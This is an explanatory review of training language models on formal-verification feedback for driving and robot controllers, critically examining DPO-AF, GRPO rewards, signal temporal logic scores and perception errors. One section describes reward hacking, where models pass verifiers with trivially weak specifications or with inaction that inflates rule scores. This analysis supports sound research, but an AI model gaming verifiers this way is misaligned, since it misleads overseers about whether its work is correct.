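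Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin Δ is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. The axis of the published margin plot runs to 20. If β is 0.1, a common choice, a margin of 20 gives a loss of −log σ(2) ≈ 0.127. The slope of the loss also falls, from 0.05 to about 0.012, so a pair the model already separates this well affects the weights about a quarter as much as a new one.

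A margin of 20 means that the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Small changes in the probabilities of many tokens (words or parts of words) can produce a factor this large. If both answers have 50 tokens, the margin reaches 20 when each preferred token becomes 22% more likely and each rejected token 18% less likely.

The margin doesn't show which of the two probabilities moved. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 25, the margin is 20 and the loss is 0.127, but the preferred answer is about 148 times less likely than before training. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be better or worse than these two.

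Yang and colleagues also track accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. It also favours short answers because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a short preferred answer may count as correct before training begins. Sampling new answers and verifying them is a more direct test, which Yang and colleagues run on a saved version of the model every 20 epochs.

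Updating all seven billion weights of Llama2-7B would take a lot of memory, so the method uses low-rank fine-tuning. This freezes a weight matrix W, adds the product of two thin matrices to give W + BA, and trains only B and A. One of the model's 4,096 × 4,096 matrices has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they have 262,144 entries, or 1.6% as many. Removing BA restores the original model, which can serve as the reference without a second copy in memory.

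*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design for a model that writes planning problems in a formal language. The model first learns to imitate correct examples, then trains with DPO on pairs labelled by a planner. This labelling is finished before DPO begins, so the planner never has to run during training. The disadvantage is that the pairs reflect the model's earlier answers, and its later mistakes may be different.

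### Training only on plans that pass

For robot programs, Yang and colleagues dropped the ranking and trained GPT-4o-mini only on programs that satisfy every rule. The loss is the average of −log p(program | task) over the programs they keep. They used 100 examples and set a maximum of 400 epochs.

Yang and colleagues argue that a program is unambiguous, so a verified one can serve as the correct answer. They also argue that supervised training needs fewer examples than ranking and converges faster. The supervised experiment used 100 examples and the ranking experiment used 3,000 pairs, but the models and tasks were different, and they don't report a direct comparison.

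This method would keep only one of the four answers in the example above, the one that scored 15. If the best answer had scored 14, it would keep none, while DPO-AF would still train the model on the differences in score. Hard tasks therefore tend to drop out of the training data. They also take a lot of sampling, since a model that passes 5% of the time needs about 2,000 attempts to produce 100 examples.

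The discarded failures contain useful information. Training on the outdoor robot's failed program paired with a similar one that looks for pedestrians again before driving on would emphasize the missing check. Training the model only to imitate the successful program gives that check no more weight than any other line.

A program can also pass because the rules never affected it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) exclude such examples in *SLoSa*. Their models write plans, fixed sequences of actions that, unlike controllers, don't react to the environment. A conventional planner first solves a problem without a safety rule. The researchers then add a rule, such as "tighten nut 1 before nut 2", and keep the problem only if the first plan breaks the rule and some other plan satisfies it.

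They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on three sets of plans of equal size and tested it on 200 problems:

| Training plans | Success | Reached the goal | Share of goal-reaching plans that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 3.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Rules that change the plan in half of the problems | 53.0% | 56.0% | 5.4% |
| Rules that change the plan in every problem | 59.0% | 59.5% | 0.8% |

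Including safety rules in the data clearly matters. The advantage of the last set over the second is less certain, because the confidence intervals for success overlap and the difference in violation rates comes from only about six plans versus one. DPO-AF has a similar built-in filter, since a rule that every answer satisfies has no effect on which answer in a pair is preferred.

### Verdicts as rewards

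Reinforcement learning can use the checker's result as a reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training against automatically checkable outcomes as the dominant recipe for improving language models after their initial training. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward rᵢ, and computes an advantage:

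Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table compares what each method would do with the four answers from the earlier example, ignoring ε.

| Rules satisfied | DPO-AF | Imitation | GRPO, one point per rule | GRPO, one point only for passing all 15 |
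|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Wins three pairs | Keeps it | +1.15 | +1.73 |
| 13 | Wins one, loses one, ties one | Discards it | +0.23 | −0.58 |
| 13 | Wins one, loses one, ties one | Discards it | +0.23 | −0.58 |
| 9 | Loses three pairs | Discards it | −1.61 | −0.58 |

GRPO handles tied answers without special treatment, and when the reward is one point for each rule satisfied, it also uses the size of the differences between rewards. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero, and Xu and colleagues skip such groups. A pass-or-fail reward makes them common. If a model passes 10% of the time, all the answers in a group of four fail about 66% of the time.

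One solution is to give partial credit according to the kind of failure. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts plans into five categories, from worst to best: plans the program can't read, plans that break a safety rule, plans that attempt an impossible action, safe plans that miss the goal, and successful plans. The reward ranges don't overlap, so progress towards the goal can't compensate for a safety violation, as it could with DPO-AF's plain count.

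Within a category, a plan scores higher if it gets further before failing. Fan and colleagues measure this progress against the length of a correct reference plan, because a model could otherwise raise its score by writing shorter plans. If the reference has ten steps and a plan breaks a rule at its third and last step, the plan gets credit for 3/10 of the way, rather than the 3/3 it would get if measured against its own length.

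*SLoSa*, a later paper with several of the same authors, changes the middle of the order by ranking an impossible action as worse than a safety violation. Xu and colleagues reason that a plan with an impossible action can't run to the end, and their verifier checks the safety rules only on plans that can. The earlier order has the questionable side effect of scoring a plan that gets stuck before reaching a danger higher than one that reaches it. But the later order gives a plan that runs and breaks a safety rule more credit than one that merely fails to run, which is also a problem.

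Both projects trained their models first by imitation and then with GRPO. In *SLoSa*, imitation raised the success rates of three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters from 0% to 59–67%, and GRPO raised them to 70.5–76%. For the smallest model, the whole gain from GRPO came from a drop in plans with impossible actions, from 36.5% to 25%. Safety violations stayed at 0.5%, which left little room for measurable improvement.

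In *SafeGen-LLM*, GRPO reduced safety violations. For Llama-8B on ferry-loading problems, they fell from 16% to 4%, while impossible actions rose from 4% to 8%. With 50 test problems, that is six fewer unsafe plans and two more with impossible actions, so the rise could easily be chance.

Fan and colleagues call their reward a "reward machine", a term that usually has a narrower meaning. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward machine as an automaton that reads the true propositions at every step, changes state and outputs a reward. In one example, the machine gives a single point when an agent has visited a red triangle, a green object and a blue object that isn't a triangle, in that order. The automaton's state records which of these the agent has already visited. Such a machine suits an agent that learns by acting in an environment, whereas DPO-AF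 evaluates a written controller before anything acts.

The same kind of reward can train models that translate English into specifications. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) rewards a translator for formulas that a program can parse and penalizes it for repairs they need, alongside other feedback from verification. A reward for valid syntax doesn't measure whether the formula means the same thing as the English sentence, so training also needs examples of correct translations.

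### Graded scores from temporal logic

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a slight violation from a severe one. Signal temporal logic (STL) can, because its basic statements compare measured quantities with limits. It assigns each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run violates it.

Suppose a drone must always stay at least 2 metres from a table. If its distances at three moments are 5, 3 and 2.4 metres, it clears the limit by 3, 1 and 0.4 metres. For "always", the robustness is the smallest of these margins, 0.4. If the closest distance were 1.5 metres, the robustness would be −0.5. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin, because the condition only has to hold at one moment.

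The driving rules can't currently produce such scores because "car from left" is either true or false. Someone would have to replace it with a measurement, such as the distance to the nearest car on the left.

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of using robustness in training. It adapted π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements, to fly a simulated drone through warehouses. The adapted model also receives an STL formula, which can change from one flight to the next. In DPO-AF, by contrast, the 15 rules are used only during training, so changing them requires retraining the model.

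Wang and colleagues recorded 3,000 flights and scored them against a large set of generated formulas. They then trained the model in two stages:

1. The model imitates 8,886 flights, each of which satisfies the formula that accompanies it.
2. The model learns from 13,494 pairs. Each pair has the same instruction, the same formula and similar starting conditions, but one flight clearly satisfies the formula and the other clearly breaks it.

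The robustness score helps select the pairs, but the second stage uses only which of the two flights ranks higher. Each pair concerns one formula, so nobody has to decide how many minor violations equal one serious one.

The second stage uses a variant of identity preference optimization (IPO) instead of DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it gets, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed margin and rises beyond it. Exact probabilities take a lot of computation for this kind of model, so Wang and colleagues estimate the margin by comparing how well the model and a frozen copy from the end of the first stage reproduce each flight.

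They also add a penalty, which they call an anchor, that applies when the model becomes worse than the frozen copy at reproducing the satisfying flight. This addresses the weakness in the DPO example above, where the margin grew even though the preferred answer became less likely.

For comparison, they trained other versions of the model by imitation while also directly maximising a smooth version of the robustness score. The results below are for formulas that appeared in training.

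| Training | Satisfied the formula | Completed the task | Mean robustness | Worst robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None with formulas | 41.3% | 90.5% | −0.35 | −9.11 |
| Imitation only | 61.7% | 87.2% | 0.49 | −5.09 |
| Imitation and robustness | 76.2% | 68.5% | 1.62 | −5.72 |
| Imitation and robustness, double weight | 78.8% | 45.0% | 2.33 | −5.79 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 82.0% | 89.0% | 0.81 | −1.62 |

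The model with the highest mean robustness completed fewer than half of its tasks. A drone that already keeps 0.4 metres more than the required distance can raise its score by flying even further away, although the rule doesn't require this and it may make the drone worse at its task. The preference-trained model had a much lower mean but satisfied the formulas more often, and its worst flight was less bad.

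For formulas with structures that were absent from training, doubling the robustness weight did almost as well as training on preferences at satisfying the formula (81.8% against 82.0%), but it completed far fewer tasks (42.0% against 87.5%). A graded score therefore seems more useful for choosing training examples than as something to maximise without limit. However, this is one experiment with simulated drones, and it scored recorded flights rather than verifying every possible run.

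Another kind of graded score comes from uncertainty about what is true. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) describes a neural network layer that represents a temporal rule as a probabilistic automaton. Suppose the rule forbids turning into a pedestrian, and the estimated probability of a violation is 10% at one moment and 20% at the next. If violations at the two moments are independent, the probability that the whole sequence satisfies the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

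Training can backpropagate this score to the network that interprets the images, which is impossible with a plain verdict. Umili and colleagues apply the method to image sequences and reinforcement learning. The score measures confidence, while STL robustness measures distance from the limit. A car that clearly misses a pedestrian by 10 centimetres would do well on confidence but badly on robustness if the rule required a metre.

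### Signs that training has gone wrong

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a "hack" as an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts. In DPO-AF, hacks can come from a faulty environment model, a faulty conversion, or formulas that don't match what people want from a driver. The loss and the number of satisfied rules can't reveal these hacks, because both depend on the same verdicts used in training.

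Doing nothing is an obvious way for a controller to gain points, as the always-stop controller showed. A similar problem has occurred in ordinary software verification, where *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model for writing specifications that a verifier found consistent with a given program. The model earned the reward with weak specifications that pass trivially. *SpecRL* (2026) gives such specifications no reward. Otherwise, an empty specification that passes can score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and the model may need many updates to recover.

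To test for inaction, researchers can compare how often controllers stop before and after training, and how many complete the requested manoeuvre when the way is clear. A rising rule score with a falling completion rate is a warning sign of inaction. A low number of violations is weak evidence of safety on its own. Fan and colleagues point out that one of their untrained models broke safety rules in only 2% of plans because most of its plans failed before the safety check.

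Training can also remove precautions that no rule requires, such as the right-turn controller's wait for a green light and the left-turn controller's check for oncoming traffic. The pairs favor keeping a check only if it raises the score. A check that no rule requires may even lower the score, because it adds a sentence that GLM2FSA could translate incorrectly.

A good test is to keep some rules out of training and verify them only at the end. For example, where turning on red is illegal, the rule □(turn right → green traffic light) would have exposed the change in the right-turn controller. It also helps to list the checks a driving instructor would expect and count how many appear in answers from before and after training.

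*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) applies the same idea to seven deliberately weakened verifiers. It trains a four-billion-parameter model against each one while an exact verifier scores every answer. The model trained against one of the weakened verifiers finished with a lower true score in every repetition than a model trained on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most repetitions. Such a loss would be hard to notice without the exact verifier.

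A third problem is that the answers become too similar. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* mentions a loss of variety as a known effect of rewards that are nearly pass or fail. This slows further training, because identical answers produce only ties, and makes sampling several answers to find one that passes less useful. For example, two models might both pass half the time on average, one with a 50% chance on every task and the other always passing half the tasks and never passing the rest. With ten attempts per task, the first finds a passing answer for 99.9% of tasks and the second for only 50%.

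Both models have the same average score, so researchers need to look at the answers themselves. They can sample 20 answers per task, convert them to automata and count how many distinct behaviors result. They can also track the share of tied pairs and the chance that at least one of several answers passes. A fall in variety isn't always bad, since some bad answers should disappear, but the chance of finding a passing answer should not fall with it.

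The last problem is overfitting. Yang and colleagues expect some overfitting to driving knowledge and vocabulary and accept it because they want a specialised model. This is reasonable, since GLM2FSA works better when answers use the expected words. They also say that overfitting gives stronger guarantees that the outputs satisfy the specifications, which goes too far, because a higher probability of a good answer is not a guarantee. A model could also memorise the training tasks without improving on other driving tasks.

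Testing on new tasks can detect memorisation, and Yang and colleagues keep a separate set of tasks for this. All versions of the same task must go in the same set, either training or test. Xu and colleagues ensure this by splitting the underlying problems, so a problem can't appear in formal notation during training and in English during the test. The usual warning sign is a growing gap between performance on the two sets. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports such a gap for a model trained on a program verifier's feedback, whose reward on new problems fell below its reward in training.

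Overfitting to vocabulary needs a separate test because new driving tasks use the same words. Fan and colleagues trained a model only on problems in formal notation, then tested it on the same kinds of problems in other formats. Its average success rate was 95.5% in the original notation, 92.5% in JSON, and 84.0% in English. For DPO-AF, researchers could rename the propositions in the rewording prompt, for example from "car from left" to "vehicle approaching on the left". A model that keeps writing "car from left" has overfit to its training vocabulary rather than using the list in the prompt.

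## What the experiments found

The Texas group has published success rates for three methods: DPO-AF on driving instructions, supervised fine-tuning on robot programs, and GLM2FSA with a person rewriting the prompt after each failed check. In all three, the controllers satisfied more rules afterwards. The group does not report how often the controllers in these experiments complete the requested task.

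### DPO-AF on driving tasks

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on about 3,000 pairs and saved a copy of the model every 20 epochs, up to epoch 200. They asked each copy for the steps of various driving tasks, converted the answers into controllers and checked these against the 15 traffic rules. The share of satisfied rules rose from about 60% to about 90%, or from nine rules per controller to between 13 and 14.

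The count rose both for tasks that had appeared in the training pairs and for tasks that had not, which is good evidence that the model did more than memorise answers. But the new tasks came with the same rules, vocabulary and conversion procedure as the old ones, so the result doesn't show that the model would obey a rule it had never trained on. Yang and colleagues print the steps for only two tasks, the right turn and the left turn. They don't give the number of tasks or the number of answers per task, so readers can't work out how precise the two percentages are.

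The average also doesn't show what share of controllers satisfy all 15 rules, which matters most to anyone who wants to use one. An average of 13.5 could mean that every controller broke one or two rules, or that half satisfied all the rules and the other half broke three.

Training with five random seeds gave similar loss curves. Yang and colleagues point out that every run started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the data. The small spread is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with other tasks or another sample of answers.

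It is also unclear how long the training lasted. The loss plot shows up to 200 "descent steps", which are called epochs in the caption. A descent step normally processes one batch, here 16 pairs, so 200 steps would be about one pass through the data, while 200 epochs would be 200 passes. In their slides, Yang and colleagues report that the loss converged after 100 epochs and that the model preferred the right answer in nearly 100% of pairs. That would be impressive if they mean 100 steps, about half a pass, but over 100 full passes the model could have memorised the pairs.

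The experiment compares the fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better driving and how much from wording that GLM2FSA converts more easily. Training a second model to imitate well-worded answers, regardless of their scores, would measure the effect of wording alone.

### The simulator test

Yang and colleagues also ran controllers generated before and after fine-tuning in the CARLA simulator and checked the recordings against the first five rules. For each rule, a larger share of recordings passed after fine-tuning. They conclude that feedback from a simulator is consistent with formal verification and can replace it when no environment model is available.

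The model improved on both measures, formal verification and simulation. But DPO needs a ranking of individual answers, and two measures can both rise on average while ranking many pairs differently. For example, only the simulator distinguishes a rare violation from a constant one. Ranking the same pairs with each measure and counting the disagreements would directly test whether the two give the same rankings.

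The controllers' task was also easier in the simulator than it would be on a road, because the simulator supplied the propositions from its own record of where every car and pedestrian was. No proposition was wrong because a camera had failed to detect a car or pedestrian.

### Robot programs

In the later work, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 100 programs for a Jackal, a small wheeled outdoor robot. All the programs had passed three driving rules, including the stop-sign rule that appears to contain a misprint. They tested copies of the model from epochs 130, 230 and 350 on separate driving tasks. The probability of satisfying each rule kept rising during training, increasing by more than 50 percent overall to nearly 100 percent.

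The untrained model did as well as the fine-tuned one when its prompt included one example program. Yang and colleagues present fine-tuning as the option for users who can't supply such an example. But collecting training data this way produces verified programs, any of which could serve as the example. On these tasks, a user could probably have stopped after finding the first program that passed verification.

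Yang and colleagues next tried the fine-tuned model on two tasks for other robots. A Jackal configured for indoor work had to fetch a backpack from a lounge, and Spot, a four-legged robot, had to find a target and send a signal. With 20 programs per task, the probability of satisfying the rules rose by an average of 30 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps with tasks "in any robot system", but two tasks are far too few to support such a broad claim.

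Samples of 20 are also small. A difference at least as large as a rise from 12 to 18 programs satisfying a rule would occur by chance about 6% of the time. It is also unclear how new the indoor task was, because the text describes its rule as part of the test on unfamiliar robots, while the caption of the results plot lists it among the rules used in training.

The model may have carried over one good habit, looking for people before every movement. This would help it do well with both robots, since the outdoor robot must not drive in the moment after it sees a pedestrian, and Spot must not navigate in the moment after it sees a person. Spot's other rules, such as signalling only when the target is in view, are a better test of whether the model has learned to follow rules in general.

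Yang and colleagues report that training took less than five minutes on a single Nvidia A100 processor, which is puzzling. OpenAI has never released the weights of GPT-4o-mini, so outside researchers can fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service, where they don't choose the hardware. The time is also surprisingly short, since 350 passes over 100 programs in five minutes would mean about 117 programs a second. Perhaps "epoch" again means a single update rather than a full pass.

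### GLM2FSA with a person in the loop

The 2022 preprint on GLM2FSA contains Yang and colleagues' case studies with GPT-3. For the version published in 2025, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 and measured success rates. There were eight tasks: turning left, turning right, going straight and making a U-turn, each at a traffic light and at a stop sign. They built 25 controllers per task, 200 in all, and checked them against five rules:

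| Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| □(¬(turn left ∨ turn right ∨ go straight) ∧ pedestrian observed) | Never drive while a pedestrian is in view |
| □(stop sign observed → ◇ stop) | At a stop sign, eventually stop |
| □(red light observed → stop ∨ turn right) | On red, either stop or turn right |
| □(◇¬(pedestrian observed ∨ car observed) → ◇¬stop) | If the road ever clears, eventually do something other than stop |
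| □(green light observed → ◇¬stop) | On green, eventually do something other than stop |

When a controller failed, the user read the counterexample and rewrote the prompt. After two rounds, the probability that the controllers satisfied the rules was more than 90%. Yang and colleagues report the improvement as 40% in their abstract.

In the published example, GPT-4's steps for a right turn at a stop sign are to wait for pedestrians, then wait for cars, then turn. A pedestrian can arrive while the controller is waiting for cars, so the pedestrian check may be outdated by the time it turns, as in the other examples. The user then told GPT-4 to turn only when the way was clear of both. The gain therefore measures how well GPT-4 follows a correction from someone who already knows what is wrong. This supports using counterexamples to guide people, but it is not evidence for automatic refinement.

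The corrected controller still has a gap. It checks for pedestrians and cars in one state, then turns in the next state without any condition. If a pedestrian appears in between, the car turns with the pedestrian in view, which breaks the intended meaning of the first rule. Yang and colleagues report that this controller passes every check. Under the printed definitions, it can do so only if their environment model never includes a pedestrian appearing at that moment.

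As printed, the first rule requires a pedestrian to be in view at all times, so any run with an empty road breaks it. Yang and colleagues explain the rule correctly in words, so the printed version is probably a misprint.

The vocabulary causes more trouble because it includes the action "observe traffic". At a stop sign, a controller that alternates between "stop" and "observe traffic" never enters the junction, yet it satisfies all five rules if the first is read as intended. At a red light, a stationary car breaks the third rule if its controller outputs "observe traffic", because that action is neither stopping nor turning right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better word choice.

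### Percentages and percentage points

Only the DPO-AF result includes both a starting and a final value. Its rise from 60% to 90% is 30 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms, and the number of broken rules per controller fell by three quarters. The other papers report gains in "percent" without specifying whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The table shows the starting value that each meaning would imply.

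| Experiment | Reported gain | Final value | Start, if the gain is in points | Start, if the gain is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot programs, driving | Over 50 percent | Nearly 100% | About 50% or less | About 67% or less |
| Robot programs, other robots | 30 percent on average | Not given in the text | Unknown | Unknown |
| GLM2FSA, two rounds of new prompts | 40 percent | Over 90% | About 50% | About 64% |

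### A second run and newer models

In *LAD-VF*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, used DPO-AF as a baseline for a method that improves the prompt instead of the model's weights. They scored plans for a Jackal by the share of 15 driving rules each plan satisfied. The language model in their pipeline writes NuSMV code itself, which removes the conversion from English.

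The fine-tuned model scored 0.978 on test tasks, an average of nearly 14.7 rules out of 15. Automatically improving the prompt scored 0.860, and including examples in the prompt scored 0.800, an average of 12 rules. A car that never moved would satisfy at least as many rules on the DPO-AF list. Fine-tuning did clearly better than examples on this longer list of rules, unlike in the robot-program experiment.

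These results support the original finding, but they are not an independent replication. The fine-tuned model also has exactly the same score on validation and test tasks, 0.978 ± 0.032, which is odd because two separate measurements would rarely agree so closely.

Another baseline, which put the rules in the prompt, scored 0.013 on the test tasks, or one satisfied rule for every five plans. Bad driving can hardly explain such a low score, because even a controller that might take any action at any moment satisfies one rule on the DPO-AF list, the one that requires it always to be doing something. Most of these plans were probably invalid code that the model checker couldn't read. If so, the score doesn't show whether a language model can follow rules it is given.

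The sample plan that Yang and colleagues print to show the format is valid but dangerous. It drives forward whenever there is no stop sign, regardless of who is on the road. At a stop sign without a green light, it turns right unless both a car from the left and a pedestrian are present. On an unconstrained road, it satisfies 5 of the 15 DPO-AF rules.

The language models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Llama2-7B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024. The newest is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Yang and colleagues compared with GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen in the 2025 paper on GLM2FSA. A stronger model would probably start well above 60%, so fine-tuning would have less to improve.

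The most comparable recent evidence comes from Xu and colleagues (2026), who trained small models for robot planning with a formal verifier's results as the reward. Their models' gains, described in the previous section, support the general idea of training on such results. But their plans are fixed sequences of actions, so they don't involve the problem that caused most of the failures here, which is that the situation changes between the check and the action.

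### Demonstrations on robots

Yang and colleagues ran several of the programs on real robots. They tested two right-turn programs on the outdoor Jackal, which drove on with a pedestrian in front of it when running the program that had failed verification but waited when running the one that had passed. The indoor robot fetched the backpack using a verified program, and the outdoor robot completed a longer route using several verified parts. In the work on GLM2FSA, Yang and colleagues also had a robot turn right at a stop sign and make a left turn.

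These runs show that the controllers work on real hardware and that a fault found by the model checker can cause a real failure. However, they are single examples, too few to estimate how often a verified controller would fail outside the laboratory.

### The argument for transfer to real cars

For DPO-AF, Yang and colleagues offer an argument instead of a road test:

1. The controller bases its decisions only on visual observations.
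2. If a vision model performs equally well in simulation and in reality, the controller behaves the same way in both.
3. A controller that satisfies the rules in simulation therefore satisfies them in reality.

To support the second step, the researchers ran Grounded SAM, a model that finds objects in images, on pictures from CARLA and on real driving photographs from the NuImages dataset. They compared its accuracy at each confidence level for cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. The accuracy curves for the two sets of images were similar, and they conclude that the controllers transfer "with the same degree of formal guarantee".

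The conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because a detector could be equally accurate in both settings and still miss one pedestrian in twenty. The comparison shows that Grounded SAM makes errors at similar rates on two sets of images. But the model checker hadn't tested the controllers with any such errors, and neither had the CARLA simulator, which supplied the true positions.

The comparison also covers too little. A detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it reports, so a curve that groups detections by confidence leaves out the pedestrians it missed. Detecting a car doesn't establish whether "car from left" is true, since that depends on the car's position and direction. Detecting a traffic light isn't enough either, because the controller needs to know its colour and whether there is an arrow. Real drivers may also do things that CARLA's traffic never does, however good the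 camera is.

More fundamentally, the meaning of a proposition is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues describe the propositions as visual observations. If "car from left" means that the detector reports a car, a verified controller obeys the rule even when the detector is wrong, provided that the environment model allows every sequence of reports. Comparing detectors would then be unnecessary, but the rule would no longer protect a car that the detector missed. If the proposition means that a car is actually there, the rule gives the protection people want, but the controller can violate it whenever the detector misses a car.

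The robot programs use the weaker meaning. "Pedestrian" is true when the function pedestrian_observed() returns true, so a robot that drives into someone it failed to detect hasn't broken the formal rule.

### The effect of missed detections

If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians and its misses are independent across encounters, the chance of at least one miss in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The table gives the same calculation for better detectors.

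| Miss rate | At least one miss in 100 encounters | At least one miss in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 63.4% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

Failing to detect a pedestrian breaks no rule if the car is waiting for another reason or isn't turning towards the pedestrian. But rule 5 forbids every right turn into a pedestrian, so a single such turn breaks it for the whole run.

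If misses are independent, a miss in one encounter does not change the chance of a miss in the next. In practice, fog, darkness and a dirty lens affect many encounters at once. Suppose the detector works perfectly on nine days out of ten and misses half of all pedestrians on the tenth, when there is fog. It still misses 5% overall. But if a car meets 100 pedestrians a day, the chance of at least one miss on a randomly chosen day is about 10%, compared with 99.4% if misses were independent. The expected number of misses per day is five in both cases, but here they all fall on foggy days, when the miss rate is ten times the overall rate.

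The way a controller waits can make the problem worse. The fine-tuned right-turn controller checks for pedestrians at every moment and turns as soon as it finds none. If a pedestrian stands on the right for ten moments and each check has an independent 5% chance of missing them, the chance that the controller starts to turn while they are there is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the controller required three clear readings in a row, that chance would be about 0.1%.

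Real errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because a pedestrian hidden behind a post stays hidden for several frames. The risk from waiting would therefore be lower than 40%, and three readings would help less than calculated.

The model checker can't catch any of this, because in the driving models the controller always reads the true state of the road. Someone could add a second proposition, "pedestrian at right seen", for what the detector reports. The controller would read that proposition, while the rule would still use "pedestrian at right" for the actual pedestrian. But if the environment model allows the detector to miss a pedestrian at any moment, every controller that ever turns right will break rule 5 on some run and fail verification.

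A yes-or-no verdict is therefore too coarse for this problem. A probabilistic model checker computes how likely a violation is, so it could compare the controller that turns after one clear reading with the one that waits for three. It would need measured miss rates, including how often misses occur together. The 2025 paper on GLM2FSA is more careful here than the DPO-AF paper. Yang and colleagues claim that a verified controller's guarantee carries over to a robot only "with accurate perceptions" and leave planning under uncertain perception to future work.

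## Compared with human and AI feedback

Yang and colleagues present formal feedback as a cheaper and less laborious replacement for human feedback, but their experiments include no model trained on human preferences, so they don't show which kind of feedback produces the better model. Evidence for that comparison has to come from other work, much of it on chatbots.

### How models learn from people and from other models

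Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. The language model gives two or more answers to a prompt, and people choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that people prefer A to B at σ(r(A) − r(B)). If A scores two points more than B, the predicted probability is 88%.
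3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The language model then maximises the average of

r − λ · KL(π, π_ref),

where KL measures how far its probabilities π have moved from those of the original model, π_ref, and λ sets the size of the penalty. DPO trains on the comparisons directly and skips the reward model.

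Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with RLHF to an untuned model with 175 billion parameters. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts this result but stresses that the reward only estimates human preference, based on a limited set of comparisons.

In AI feedback, another language model makes the comparisons. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) prompts this model with a conversation and two possible responses. The model must answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which response better fits a given principle, regardless of other merits. The rest of the process can work as it does with human choices.

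### What a label costs

The cost of a human comparison depends mostly on how long the answers are and how hard they are to judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, so a set the size of DPO-AF's would have taken them one to one and a half weeks and cost at most $2,100.

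Harder comparisons take longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. At that speed, 3,000 pairs would take about 349 hours.

AI labels are far cheaper than human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares their costs for a simpler job, identifying hate speech in TikTok comments. Human labels cost $0.083 each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each.

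A model checker needs only computing time for each extra pair, but someone first has to write the rules and the environment models. Yang and colleagues say that their method greatly reduces labour without reporting how many hours this preparation took. For an estimate, assume that an expert who costs $100 an hour spends:

- 40 hours on five environment models;
- 30 hours on writing and testing 15 rules;
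- 10 hours on the vocabulary and on checking the conversion into automata.

These 80 hours cost $8,000. The table compares this with several ways of having people rank the answers. The times and hourly rates in all rows but the first are assumptions. The example leaves out computing costs and instructions for raters.

| Human ranking | Cost per pair | Cost of 3,000 pairs | Pairs needed before formal feedback is cheaper |
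|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's highest price | $0.70 | $2,100 | About 11,400 |
| One rater, 3 minutes at $30 an hour | $1.50 | $4,500 | About 5,300 |
| Three raters, 3 minutes each at $30 an hour | $4.50 | $13,500 | About 1,800 |
| One driving instructor, 7 minutes at $60 an hour | $7.00 | $21,000 | About 1,100 |

For 3,000 pairs, formal feedback saves money only if the comparisons need several raters or an expert. It becomes more economical if training continues, because a second round with 3,000 new pairs would cost another $4,500 with one ordinary rater but almost nothing with the model checker. The checker can also rescore all the old answers if a rule changes.

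New situations have the opposite effect. Adding a type of junction would take eight more expert hours, or $800, enough to pay for about 530 human comparisons at $1.50 each. A reward model also spreads the cost of human labels, since it can score any number of new answers after the first few thousand comparisons.

Formal feedback can't match the price of AI feedback. An AI model would rank 3,000 pairs for $30 even at one cent per pair, which is ten times the cost of a TikTok label. Rules and environment models are therefore worth paying for only if they give better labels.

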